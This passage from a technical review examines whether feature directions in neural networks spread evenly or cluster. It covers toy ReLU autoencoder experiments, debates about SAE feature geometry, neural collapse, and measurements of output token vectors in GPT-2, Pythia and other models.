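Jermyn considered a loss that adds a penalty ℓ for each pair of features, which is zero for perpendicular directions and grows with the overlap. If N features are split evenly among k perpendicular subspaces of a d-dimensional space, only about one pair in k has any overlap. But each subspace has only d/k dimensions for its N/k features, so the overlaps within a group are larger. Whether splitting lowers the total loss depends on how steeply ℓ rises. Jermyn measures this by α, the percentage increase in the penalty for a 1% increase in overlap. Doubling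 an overlap doubles its penalty when α = 1 and multiplies it by 16 when α = 4. The loss is therefore lower for one undivided space with many mild overlaps when α is large, and for many small groups with fewer but stronger overlaps when α is small.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that splitting had seemed wasteful to him because he had been picturing a loss equal to the sum of squared overlaps. In his example, a network with 1,000 features in 100 dimensions can spread them over all 100, or put 500 in the first 50 dimensions and 500 in the other 50. The split makes 250,000 of the 499,500 pairs exactly perpendicular, but the overlaps inside each half are larger. Nanda concluded that neither arrangement is correct in itself, and that the choice depends on the loss. He added that in a real model the penalty for an overlap would vary from pair to pair, and would be higher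 for important or correlated features and lower for sparse ones.

Nanda still doubted that separate subspaces were the only way to get many right angles. Eight directions at 45° intervals in a plane include many perpendicular pairs without splitting into groups. Jermyn agreed, but compared how many perpendicular pairs each arrangement would give. In Nanda's example, ten overlapping sets of 100 perpendicular directions would give about 50,000, a fifth of the number from separate subspaces. Jermyn allowed that some other arrangement might do better still.

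Another reader, Aryan Bhatt, noticed that the best number of groups rose with α in Jermyn's formula, the opposite of what Jermyn had claimed in the post. Jermyn traced this to an approximation that fails for large overlaps. He redid the calculation numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions and found that the best number of groups does fall as α rises, and that an undivided space is best once α is slightly above 2.

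An exact argument from the overlap bound puts the turning point at 2 if the cost of a pair is |wᵢ · wⱼ|^α:

- For α below 2, |x|^α is at least x² for every overlap x, since no overlap exceeds 1 in size. The total cost is therefore at least N(N − d)/d, and it equals that value only if the set is a tight frame whose overlaps are all 0 or ±1. The repeated basis is such a set, so it is optimal whenever N is a multiple of d.
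- For α equal to 2, all tight frames cost the same, whether or not they split into groups.
- For α above 2, a given total squared overlap costs least when all the overlaps have the same size. A set that meets the Welch bound is then optimal, where one exists.

The sum of squared overlaps that Nanda pictured is no lower when features spread through one large space than when they are split between two halves of it, as long as each half is a tight frame. A power-law penalty on overlap rewards an even spread only if it grows faster than the square of the overlap.

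### What a ReLU readout changes

A network's effective α depends partly on what the network does after the dot product. If features are never negative and a ReLU follows the dot product, a negative overlap may cause no error. Shi and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which two features share one dimension with directions +1 and −1. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover the two features exactly unless both are active, when they cancel and both readings are zero. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for keeping one feature and always reading the other as zero. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension gives one fiftieth of the error. Yet the overlap of −1 is the worst possible value under both total squared overlap and largest absolute overlap. A linear readout could explain only half of each feature's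 variance, however sparse the features were.

A space of d dimensions holds at most 2d directions with no positive overlaps among them, for example d perpendicular axes and their opposites. In Gemma 2 2B, that limit is 4,608 directions. Any larger set has some positive overlaps, and the network needs a negative bias to suppress the false readings they cause. With a bias of −b, an active feature of strength 1 causes no false reading of any feature whose overlap with it is below b.

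Jermyn uses this mechanism to explain how sparsity affects the grouping. When features are very sparse, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. The bias removes the effect of small overlaps, so only the largest ones add to the loss, which corresponds to a large α. When many features are active at once, every pair can interfere and the average overlap matters more, which corresponds to a small α. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that the groups occupied larger subspaces as features became sparser.

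Walker's assumption is therefore most likely to hold when features are sparse, but the bias also limits how far the loss pushes directions apart. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.12. If the features are 0 or 1 and only one is active, a bias of −0.12 removes all the false readings. The active feature's reading drops to 0.88, and rescaling the weights and the bias restores it to 1. The error is then zero for random directions, so spreading them further can't reduce it.

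When several features are active, small overlaps add up and the threshold can fail. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove how many active features a tied ReLU readout can handle if it only has to identify which features are active. For nearly tight frames with low overlaps and features that are active at random, the readout succeeds with high probability when the expected number of active features is up to the order of d/ln N. If it must succeed for every combination of k features, they guarantee success for k up to the order of √d for tight frames with overlaps of equal size, and √(d/ln N) for random Gaussian vectors. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for a perfectly even arrangement is larger than for a random one by a factor of √(ln N), which is about 3 for 16,384 features. This advantage concerns the worst combination of features,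 which a network may seldom or never encounter in training.

### Whether the positions carry meaning

In an Apollo Research essay on SAE feature geometry, Jake Mendel argues that the positions of feature vectors carry information, so their arrangement matters beyond the errors it causes. He imagines someone trying to build a working copy of an activation space from a list of its features and the inputs that activate each one, using any nearly orthogonal set of directions. Mendel claims that the copy would be less useful to the model because the real positions reflect relations between features. His evidence includes the circle of weekdays and feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones that point in related directions.

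Mendel suspects that such structure is everywhere and that researchers have noticed only what is easy to see in two dimensions. One of the researchers who found the circles was less sure. He commented on the Apollo Research essay that his team had looked through about 2,000 clusters of SAE features from the model Mistral 7B, and only the weekdays and the months were clearly interesting. He added that their method might have missed other shapes. Still, the model does seem to use the circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues moved a model's hidden state along the circle and found that its output changed predictably.

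The best reply to Mendel is that correlations between features might explain their positions. He partly anticipates this, allowing that a more sophisticated explanation could include the correlations. In a later review of the essay, Adam Scherlis objected that this concession gives "the entire game away", because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the positions.

"Correlation" can mean two things here. If it means the overlaps between directions, Scherlis is right, because the Gram matrix fixes the directions up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space, but then the reply only restates the positions. To explain them, the correlations have to be the statistical ones in Σ, which describe which features are active together, and someone has to show that training turns Σ into a particular arrangement. This is true of a tied linear readout with free lengths, where the principal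 components of Σ determine WᵀW as long as the eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off differ. Prieto and colleagues show something similar in small ReLU networks, where the months form a circle because of how month words occur together in text. But they introduce a separate distinction between kinds of features to explain structure that appears without correlations.

A correlation by itself also does not determine whether two features should be close together or far apart. Nanda expected networks to keep correlated features apart, because features that are active together interfere more often. Prieto and colleagues find cases in which such features work better close together. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective. The reply that appeals to correlations is plausible, but for ReLU readouts we cannot derive a definite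 prediction from it without specifying the loss.

Neither side of this dispute supports the uniformity assumption. Another commenter on the essay described a version of the superposition hypothesis that would support it, in which only the total interference on each feature matters, not which other features cause it. He considered that version "pretty well falsified". It resembles the case of uncorrelated features with equal variance, where R depends only on the total squared overlap. If correlations explain the positions, that case doesn't apply. If they don't, the model uses particular angles for some other purpose, and an even spread would remove those angles.

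### Stopping short of the global minimum

Walker's third challenge is that training probably never reaches the global minimum of the loss. This presupposes that feature directions are evenly spread at that minimum. If features have unequal variances or are correlated, a model could reach the minimum and still have unevenly spread directions. With separate linear readouts and no noise, many arrangements of the directions can achieve the same minimum loss.

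Where the loss favours a tight frame, a network can come close to one without reaching the minimum. Total squared overlap exceeds its lowest value by exactly Σₖ(λₖ − N/d)². If 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions have a total 1% above the minimum, their eigenvalues typically differ by about 9% from the common value they would have in a tight frame. Every local minimum of this total is also a global minimum. In any stationary arrangement that isn't tight, the axes with the largest eigenvalue hold more directions than they have dimensions, and tilting some of those directions the right way towards an emptier axis lowers the total. This isn't guaranteed for a language model's loss, but failing to reach that loss's global minimum doesn't in itself imply an uneven spread.

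Incomplete training also doesn't explain the clustering Walker found well. If training starts from nearly even random directions and the loss only pushes them apart, stopping early should leave them between the random and optimal arrangements, with few overlaps larger than chance would produce. Walker's SAE directions have many more large overlaps than random directions do. Either something in training favoured the clustering or the SAEs introduced it.

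## Experiments on small networks with known features

A researcher who generates a network's training data knows its features in advance and can read their directions directly from the weights. This doesn't require an SAE, so any clustering must come from the network's training. Almost all of these experiments use the same small network, and they differ mainly in how far the features are from being equal and independent.

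### The tied ReLU autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard set-up in 2022. Their network takes a list f of N feature values, compresses it into d numbers and tries to restore it:

h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the vector that feature i adds to h, and the readout for feature i uses the same vector. Training sets both the length and the direction wᵢ of each column, and can drop a feature by shrinking its column to zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

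Without the ReLU, the network represents only the d most important features, at right angles to one another, no matter how sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as most features are active most of the time. As the sparsity S rises, the ReLU network begins to represent more features than it has dimensions, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions.

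### Equal, independent features

In their main experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 features the same importance and sparsity and compressed them into 30 dimensions. To measure how much room each feature had, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. If all columns have length one, a feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the two overlaps of −0.5 give 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, it is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. In general, p unit vectors that form a tight frame in k dimensions have a dimensionality of k/p each.

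The dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions instead of varying smoothly with sparsity. These fractions were 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 (a square antiprism, roughly a cube with its top face turned by 45°). The average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities.

The square antiprism also solves the Thomson problem for eight charges on an ordinary sphere. If only feature j is active and the biases are zero, every other feature i adds ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ fⱼ)² to the loss. Each pair of features therefore behaves like two charges that stop repelling each other once the angle between them reaches 90°. Five charges on a sphere form a triangle around the equator and a pair at the poles. Elhage and colleagues found features with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, the values for the triangle and the pair taken separately, but none at 3/5, the average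 for the whole shape.

At a dimensionality of 1/2, a 30-dimensional space holds 60 features as 30 opposite pairs. If the pairs are at right angles to one another, the features lie along the axes and their opposites, which have the lowest hyperspherical energy of any 60 directions. Walker's assumption holds about as well as it can for this arrangement. But the dimensionality alone doesn't establish that the features are arranged this way, since two features with identical directions also have 1/2 each. Identical directions would increase the loss, because the ReLU readout would output both features whenever either was active. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes almost "too elegant to be true" and believed there was a good chance that they were partly specific to this network.

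Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, repeated the experiment in 3,200 runs with 1,024 equal features, 16 to 512 dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In every run, the dimensionalities added up to roughly d. The team then proved that if the sum is exactly d, every represented Wᵢ is an eigenvector of WWᵀ. When W has full rank, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Dᵢ ≤ Wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wᵢ, and these bounds add up to d. The sum can therefore reach d only if every Dᵢ equals its bound, which for a represented feature requires Wᵢ to be an eigenvector. Features with different eigenvalues then lie in perpendicular subspaces, and features that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame within their subspace. For example, a triangle and an opposite pair in three dimensions have eigenvalues of 3/2 in the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's axis.

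This accounts for the separate groups that Elhage and colleagues saw, but a sum close to d does not by itself show an even spread, because a repeated basis also reaches d exactly. Random directions of length one come close to d when they far outnumber the dimensions. Their dimensionalities add up to about Nd/(N + d − 1), which is 15.8 for 1,024 directions in 16 dimensions but only about 342 in 512 dimensions. The observed sums therefore indicate an organised arrangement only at moderate sparsity, where the network represents a few features per dimension. At high sparsity, Ivanov and colleagues found sums slightly below d and some features spread over several eigenvalues, as random directions would be. They have checked the sums only in this kind of network.

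### Changing the loss or the readout

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil argue that mean squared error is an unusually bad loss for studying superposition. They trained autoencoders with separate weights for writing and reading, no bias and no ReLU. Three, four or five features shared two dimensions, each feature was 0 or 1, and in most runs exactly one was active at a time. They trained every network five times with each of four losses:

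- With squared error, the directions followed no clear pattern, and some often lay almost on top of one another.
- With the fourth power of the error, directions stayed apart from one another and from one another's opposites.
- Cross-entropy, which scores how confidently a network picks the one right answer, gave the clearest superposition.
- Binary cross-entropy, which scores each feature separately, did well with three features, but with four or five the network kept two at roughly right angles and dropped the rest.

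Linda and Phil calculate that three features at 120° have the same squared error as an arrangement that leaves one of them out. They suspect that every arrangement that spans the space has the same error if the readout is optimal, but they don't prove it. The earlier argument about separate readouts proves this when only one feature is active at a time. Each feature then has a mean square of 1/N, so using mean squares in place of variances gives a smallest error of (N − d)/N for any spanning set.

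With two of five features active, the arrangements no longer have equal squared error, and a lopsided one has lower error than an even one. The number of active features is always two, and a network without a bias does best if it can recover that constant from h. This requires some vector a with a · Wᵢ = 1 for every feature, which puts all five directions in the same half of the plane.

The post overgeneralizes about toy models. Elhage and colleagues and Ivanov and colleagues both got superposition with squared error because a ReLU followed their readout. The problem arises when squared error is combined with a linear readout trained without constraints. The success of the fourth power fits the turning point at α = 2 found earlier.

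Training can also penalise interference indirectly. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to do the most damage. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks represented fewer features than networks trained normally. Each remaining feature's overlaps with the others added up to about −1 on average, which Elimadi interprets as a preference for opposite pairs. But the total is −1 for any set of unit vectors that sum to zero, including a triangle, a pentagon or a much larger even arrangement. The result therefore shows that these networks reduced interference by dropping features, but not how they arranged the features they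 kept.

### Features of unequal importance or frequency

Elhage and colleagues compressed 20 features into five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. As sparsity rose, the less important features began sharing dimensions while the most important ones still had their own. In a network with two features and one dimension, small changes in importance or sparsity abruptly switched the best solution between dropping one feature and placing the two in opposite directions.

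They also varied how often one feature was active. Five features in a plane, each active on 5% of inputs, form a regular pentagon. When one of them was active more often, the other four moved away from it, and when it was active less often, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the best arrangement had the other four in two opposite pairs and no direction for the rare feature. To find these arrangements, the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. Walker's worry about the global minimum is therefore justified even for five features in two dimensions, although here the arrangement at the minimum was itself uneven.

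Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied the same kind of network at a larger scale, with 10,240 independent features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. On average, one feature was active per input, and active features had values between 0 and 2. Feature frequency fell with rank exponentially, linearly or as a power law. In a second set of networks, with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^β, with β between 0 and 2.

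Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition in these networks. With ordinary weight decay, the networks represented only the most frequent features, about as many as they had dimensions. With negative weight decay, the update pulled each column towards length one, and the networks represented all the features. The negative setting therefore built a central assumption of the theory, that every direction has length one, into the training procedure.

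When all features were represented, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d for all three frequency patterns. The fitted exponents were 1.01 for the exponential, 1.0 for the power law and 0.89 for the straight line. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the squared overlaps, which also fall as 1/d. Doubling the number of dimensions halves the typical squared overlap and therefore the squared error from interference.

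The column lengths fell into two groups, slightly above one for frequent features and slightly below one for rare features. Around d²/2 columns were long, which is close to the limit on how many can have equal overlaps. Where d²/2 exceeded N, all N columns were long. The mean squared overlap of the long columns was close to the square of the Welch bound. The short columns overlapped more, with mean squared overlaps above 1/d and in some networks close to 1.

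Neither the 1/d scaling nor the closeness to the bound shows that training spread the frequent features evenly, because random directions scale the same way and are also close to the bound. For about d²/2 directions, capped at 1,000, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is only 5% to 18% below that of random directions at the widths used in the second set of networks. This gap is hard to see on a plot where the overlaps fall tenfold.

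A further measurement in the paper's appendix does separate the two possibilities. Liu and colleagues calculated the variance of the absolute overlaps among the long columns. This variance is zero if all overlaps have the same size and about 0.36/d for random directions. It is nearly 1/d for a large repeated basis, so a low value also rules out tight clusters of that kind. In most of the networks, the variance was well below the random value, especially when the features had similar frequencies, but it could exceed that value when β was large.

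These networks arranged their frequent features more evenly than chance, but only when the frequencies were not too unequal. The rare features remained crowded together, so the set as a whole was uneven. For β well above 1, the loss fell faster than 1/d, with an exponent of about 2(β − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that the most frequent features then overlap especially little, at the expense of the rest. They haven't solved the network mathematically, and they acknowledge that dividing the features into two groups is a simplification, since the space a feature gets may decrease gradually as its frequency falls.

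### Correlated features

Elhage and colleagues made some features correlated by activating them only together, and others anticorrelated by allowing only one feature of a set to be active at a time. Correlated features had perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, their directions were close together, so that their interference was positive. When there was even less room, they merged into a single direction for their average, and the network no longer represented them separately. Anticorrelated features tended to have opposite directions.

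Feature directions can stay evenly spread even when some features are correlated. For example, six features in three dimensions, made up of two correlated sets of three, often formed an octahedron. The directions within each set were perpendicular, and opposite corners belonged to different sets. Three correlated pairs in a plane formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, but the two directions in each pair merged as the features became less sparse.

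Real text has many more correlations than a few artificial pairs. Prieto and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each feature is 1 if its word appears in a passage of 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) and 0 otherwise. These features are known exactly but have the frequencies and correlations of ordinary writing. They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million such passages.

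With 200 dimensions, words on related subjects, such as sports or the sciences, pointed in similar directions. The grouping was weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay. This evidence comes mostly from two-dimensional UMAP maps, which place each word near its nearest neighbours but don't show how much their directions overlap. Prieto and colleagues don't compare the whole set with random directions.

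These experiments show constructive interference directly. If two features are always active together, they can share one direction in which each has a squared length of 1/2. Each reading then gets 1/2 from its own feature and 1/2 from the other, for the correct total of 1. The two columns together have a squared length of 1, compared with 2 for separate directions of length one, so weight decay favours the shared direction. However, whenever only one of the features is active, the absent one gets a false reading of 1/2.

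The network treats the word "Beatles" in much the same way. It barely reconstructs the word when "Beatles" is the only word in the input. Across real passages, its output explains more than half of the variance in whether the word is present, and the reconstruction is better than for the word alone in 81% of the passages that contain it. Related words supply the missing signal. When they appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false signal they produce.

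In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months form a circle. No month is perpendicular to the others, yet a separately trained linear readout recovers them with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Large overlaps therefore don't imply large errors. Words that the network restores badly, with an R² below 0.3, also form meaningful groups, so a cluster can contain features that can be recovered accurately or features that the network hardly represents individually.

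The number of dimensions also affects how a network arranges its features. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations form a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the feature directions in that circle. From six dimensions, just enough for 12 features in six opposite pairs, the networks used opposite pairs. At 12 dimensions, all the feature directions were perpendicular to each other. In the Wikipedia networks, the directions for the months approached right angles at a width where those for the first ten Roman numerals still kept their order. This agrees with the order of preference that Elhage and colleagues found.

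Column lengths make these clusters harder to interpret. In the principal-component solution for a tied linear readout, WWᵀ is the identity matrix, so the columns at their original lengths form a tight frame even if those for related words point the same way. Rescaling every column to length one, as Gemma Scope does with decoder directions, removes this property, so the unit directions can look bunched even though the network uses all its dimensions equally.

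Structure can come from the task as well as from correlations. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to tell which of eight compass directions leads from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and no repeated pairs. A linear readout of the network's learned city vectors recovered the cities' coordinates with an R² of 0.98 on cities not used to fit the readout. Accuracy on the task fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. Neighbouring cities have similar vectors here because the task depends on their positions, so spacing the vectors evenly would destroy information the network needs.

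### Conditions for even spread and for clusters

| Features | Training conditions | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | Tied ReLU readout, squared error (Elhage and colleagues; Ivanov and colleagues) | Perpendicular groups, each close to a tight frame |
| Equal, one active at a time | Separate linear readout, squared error (Linda and Phil) | No consistent arrangement |
| Equal, one active at a time | Separate linear readout, fourth power of the error (Linda and Phil) | Directions kept apart |
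| Independent, similar frequencies | Tied ReLU readout, lengths pulled towards one (Liu and colleagues) | Frequent features more even than random |
| Independent, very unequal frequencies | Tied ReLU readout, lengths pulled towards one (Liu and colleagues) | Rare features crowded, frequent ones given more room |
| Words in real text | Tied ReLU readout, few dimensions or weight decay (Prieto and colleagues) | Related words close together |

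Features in a language model are neither equally frequent nor independent, so on this evidence their directions are more likely to cluster than to spread evenly. The comparison is imperfect because these small networks only reconstruct their input, mostly through a tied readout, whereas a language model predicts the next token through many layers. Still, Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had already appeared in a text.

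The effect of width is probably the most problematic result for Walker's relative comparison. The same words formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800. A model whose features are more evenly spread may therefore just have more dimensions for them.

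## Measurements on the output token vectors of language models

A language model's final layer holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and anyone with the weights can read these vectors directly. Each vector stands for a known token, so these directions clearly belong to the model, whereas the directions an SAE finds may not.

### How the final layer scores tokens

The final layer takes the last activation vector h and gives token i the score zᵢ = wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is the token's output vector. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

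pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The training loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln pₜ, where t is the token that actually comes next. The smallest GPT-2 model has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so its output vectors have to overlap.

Suppose every output vector has length one, and h has length s and points along the correct token's vector. The loss is then

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠t} exp(−s(1 − wⱼ · wₜ))).

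With s = 20 and 50,000 other token vectors, all at right angles to the correct one, the loss is 0.0001. If one of them instead has an overlap of 0.9 with the correct vector, the loss rises to 0.13. An overlap of 0.5 raises it only to 0.00015. Like the steep power laws that favoured an even spread, the exponential penalises a very close pair far more than a moderately close one.

Small overlaps between random directions make the sum over the wrong tokens larger by a factor of about exp(s²/2d) than it would be if those tokens' directions were all at right angles to the correct token's direction. For s = 20, this is an increase of 30% in 768 dimensions and 5% in 4,096. Once the increase is small, doubling the width halves it.

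The next token in real text is usually uncertain, which can favour overlap between output vectors. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" are equally likely, h must give both a high score. An h of length s halfway between two unit vectors with overlap c gives each a score of s√((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71s when they are perpendicular and 0.95s when c = 0.8. Placing interchangeable tokens close together can therefore lower cross-entropy, as long as the context seldom makes one much more likely than the other.

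### Overlap and width in four model families

After their experiments on small networks, Liu, Liu and Gore measured the output vectors of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features, scaled every output vector to length one and averaged the squared overlaps between vectors. The average fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width.

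They also fitted each model's loss with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^α, and obtained α = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla scaling law, an earlier formula relating loss to the number of parameters, they converted the number of parameters to width and obtained α = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to the exponent of 1 that their theory predicts.

These results show that overlap shrinks with width. As in the small networks, though, they can't distinguish an even spread from a random or mildly clustered one. The table gives the mean squared overlap of 50,000 vectors as a multiple of the random value, 1/d. The clustered set consists of random groups of six vectors, and any two vectors in the same group overlap by 0.5. The last column gives the exponent that a straight line from the narrowest to the widest model would give.

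| Arrangement | 768 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most even | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Groups of six | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.93 |

All three would look like 1/d on a logarithmic plot, especially since the points come from four families whose vocabularies differ in size. Vectors that occupy only half of the dimensions would have twice the random value at every width and still give an exponent of 1. The exponent for the loss is no more decisive, and it is harder to interpret because the larger models in a family are usually deeper as well as wider.

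### Neural collapse with more classes than dimensions

Predicting the next token is a classification problem with one class per token. In 2020 Vardan Papyan and two colleagues described neural collapse, a pattern in how image classifiers arrange their classes when training continues after they have stopped making errors on the training data. The activations for each class converge to their mean. Measured from the overall average, these class means have equal lengths and the largest possible angles between them, so the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

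This arrangement, a regular simplex, requires C to be at most d + 1. For more classes, Liu, Yu and colleagues propose that the class means and weight vectors approach equally spaced points on the sphere. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits using only two dimensions. After training, the ten class means had an average hyperspherical energy close to 0.917, the minimum for ten points on a circle.

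Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, describe the same limit in terms of margins, where a margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. They find that training maximises the smallest margin, and prove this under some technical conditions for a simplified model in which the optimiser can place the last-layer activations anywhere on a sphere. Maximising the smallest margin rules out the repeated basis, since two classes with identical vectors have a margin of zero. For a classifier that meets these conditions, the theory supports something close to Walker's assumption.

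Language models don't meet these conditions. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that tokens far outnumber dimensions, token frequencies are very unequal, the same context can precede different tokens, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data. They add that the earlier many-class studies reached their ratio of classes to dimensions by drastically reducing the number of dimensions.

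### Uniformity and loss in small language models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models for 1, 3 or 10 passes on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters, widths from 64 to 1,024 and 1 to 12 layers. For each token, Wu and Papyan computed a class mean by averaging h over all the contexts that come just before it. They then subtracted the average of all the class means from each one and scaled the results to length one. They measured uniformity by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the logarithm of the inverse distance between two class means. A lower value means a more even spread.

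Uniformity improved with model size and training, and models with more uniform class means had lower validation loss. But part of the trend with width would appear even if the class means were random. For random directions in d dimensions, the coefficient has a size of about 1.44/√d, which falls from 0.18 at width 64 to 0.045 at width 1,024.

The same problem affects their finding on individual overlaps. The average overlap fell to about 0.001 in larger models while its coefficient of variation rose, which they interpret as interference becoming concentrated in certain pairs. But the coefficient is calculated by dividing by the average, so an average this close to zero inflates it whether or not interference became concentrated.

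Wu and Papyan avoided the effect of width by training 21 copies of a model with two layers and 768 dimensions, varying only the order of the training data. Differences in uniformity accounted for 49% of the variance in validation loss, and in a permutation test, an association this strong had a probability of 0.0002 of arising by chance. This supports uniformity as an indicator of performance, though the evidence comes from a single small architecture after one pass through the data. It also doesn't show that uniformity caused the lower loss, since a favourable order of the data could have improved both.

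The class means are averages of activations. Wu and Papyan found that they did not align with the output vectors, and that alignment did not improve consistently with scale. A more even spread of class means is therefore only indirect evidence about how evenly the output vectors are spread.

### Class means in larger models

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) covers 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In this preprint, Abrahao withdraws some earlier evidence of his or her own for neural collapse, because the average cosine between class means is uninformative once their mean has been subtracted. Elimadi's measurement had the same weakness. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if all C of them have the same length, their average cosine is −1/(C − 1) even when they form tight clusters.

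The activations show little sign of collapse. In 13 of the 14 models, between 79% and 91% of the variance in activations lies among contexts that precede the same token. This share doesn't change consistently with model size. Abrahao argues that more training wouldn't remove this variance, because the model uses it to store information about the context. Abrahao proves that, for a choice between two tokens, the activations must vary by at least an amount proportional to the information the context gives about that choice.

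Training did not steadily reduce the differences between groups of tokens either. Abrahao sorted the tokens into ten categories by clustering their class means. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. The models' predictions improved during both the fall and the later rise.

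Abrahao also derives a reason for unevenness in the output vectors. Weight decay penalises the squared length of each vector. Within a category of n tokens, the total penalty is n times the squared length of the category's mean vector, plus the sum of the squared deviations from that mean. A mean vector of a given length therefore adds more to the penalty when the category has more tokens. In a simplified problem with two categories, the length of each mean vector is inversely proportional to the number of tokens in its category. Categories with more tokens had shorter mean vectors in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary coverage and categorisation that Abrahao tested. This order alone doesn't establish that weight decay is the cause, because the mean of n random unit vectors also gets shorter as n grows, roughly as 1/√n.

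### The common direction

Output vectors often share a large common component. Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk traced this to Adam, the most widely used training algorithm for language models. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is (pᵢ − 1)h for the correct token and pᵢh for every other token. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the correct token's vector towards h and the others away from it. Because the probabilities add up to one, these movements cancel and the mean of the output vectors doesn't change.

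Adam divides each step by a running estimate of how large the gradients for that weight usually are. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps relative to those of common tokens. The movements no longer cancel, and the mean drifts away from the origin.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, tested a version of Adam that uses the same estimate for every token. They trained models with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of text, using one matrix both for the output vectors and for the embeddings that represent input tokens:

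| Measurement | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean vector ÷ average vector length | 0.63–0.82 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Isotropy score (1 is best) | 0.10–0.44 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Correlation with human ratings of word similarity | 0.03–0.16 | 0.55–0.58 |

If the vectors all had the same length, a ratio of 0.63 to 0.82 would correspond to an average overlap of 0.40 to 0.67. Removing this large overlap changed the test loss very little, with results ranging from an increase of 0.01 to a decrease of 0.06. By comparison, increasing model size from 125 to 355 million parameters lowered the loss by about 0.2. Anyone who ranked these models by the raw evenness of their output vectors would greatly overestimate how much their predictions differ.

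This is because adding the same vector c to every output vector adds c · h to every score, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) lists reasons the shift can still matter, including limited numerical precision, weight decay and the use of one matrix for input and output.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) compares dozens of models and finds that they fall into two groups. Most of the narrower models have average cosines between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of them use one matrix for input and output. In the wider models, the cosines are tightly clustered around zero. An average cosine of 0.5 implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.25, about 500 times the value for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. The squared overlaps in such a model can match the 1/d result only after the mean vector is subtracted. The paper concludes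 that models in the narrower group don't use superposition in their embeddings, but a shift shared by all the vectors would produce the same cosines even if the vectors were well spread around their mean.

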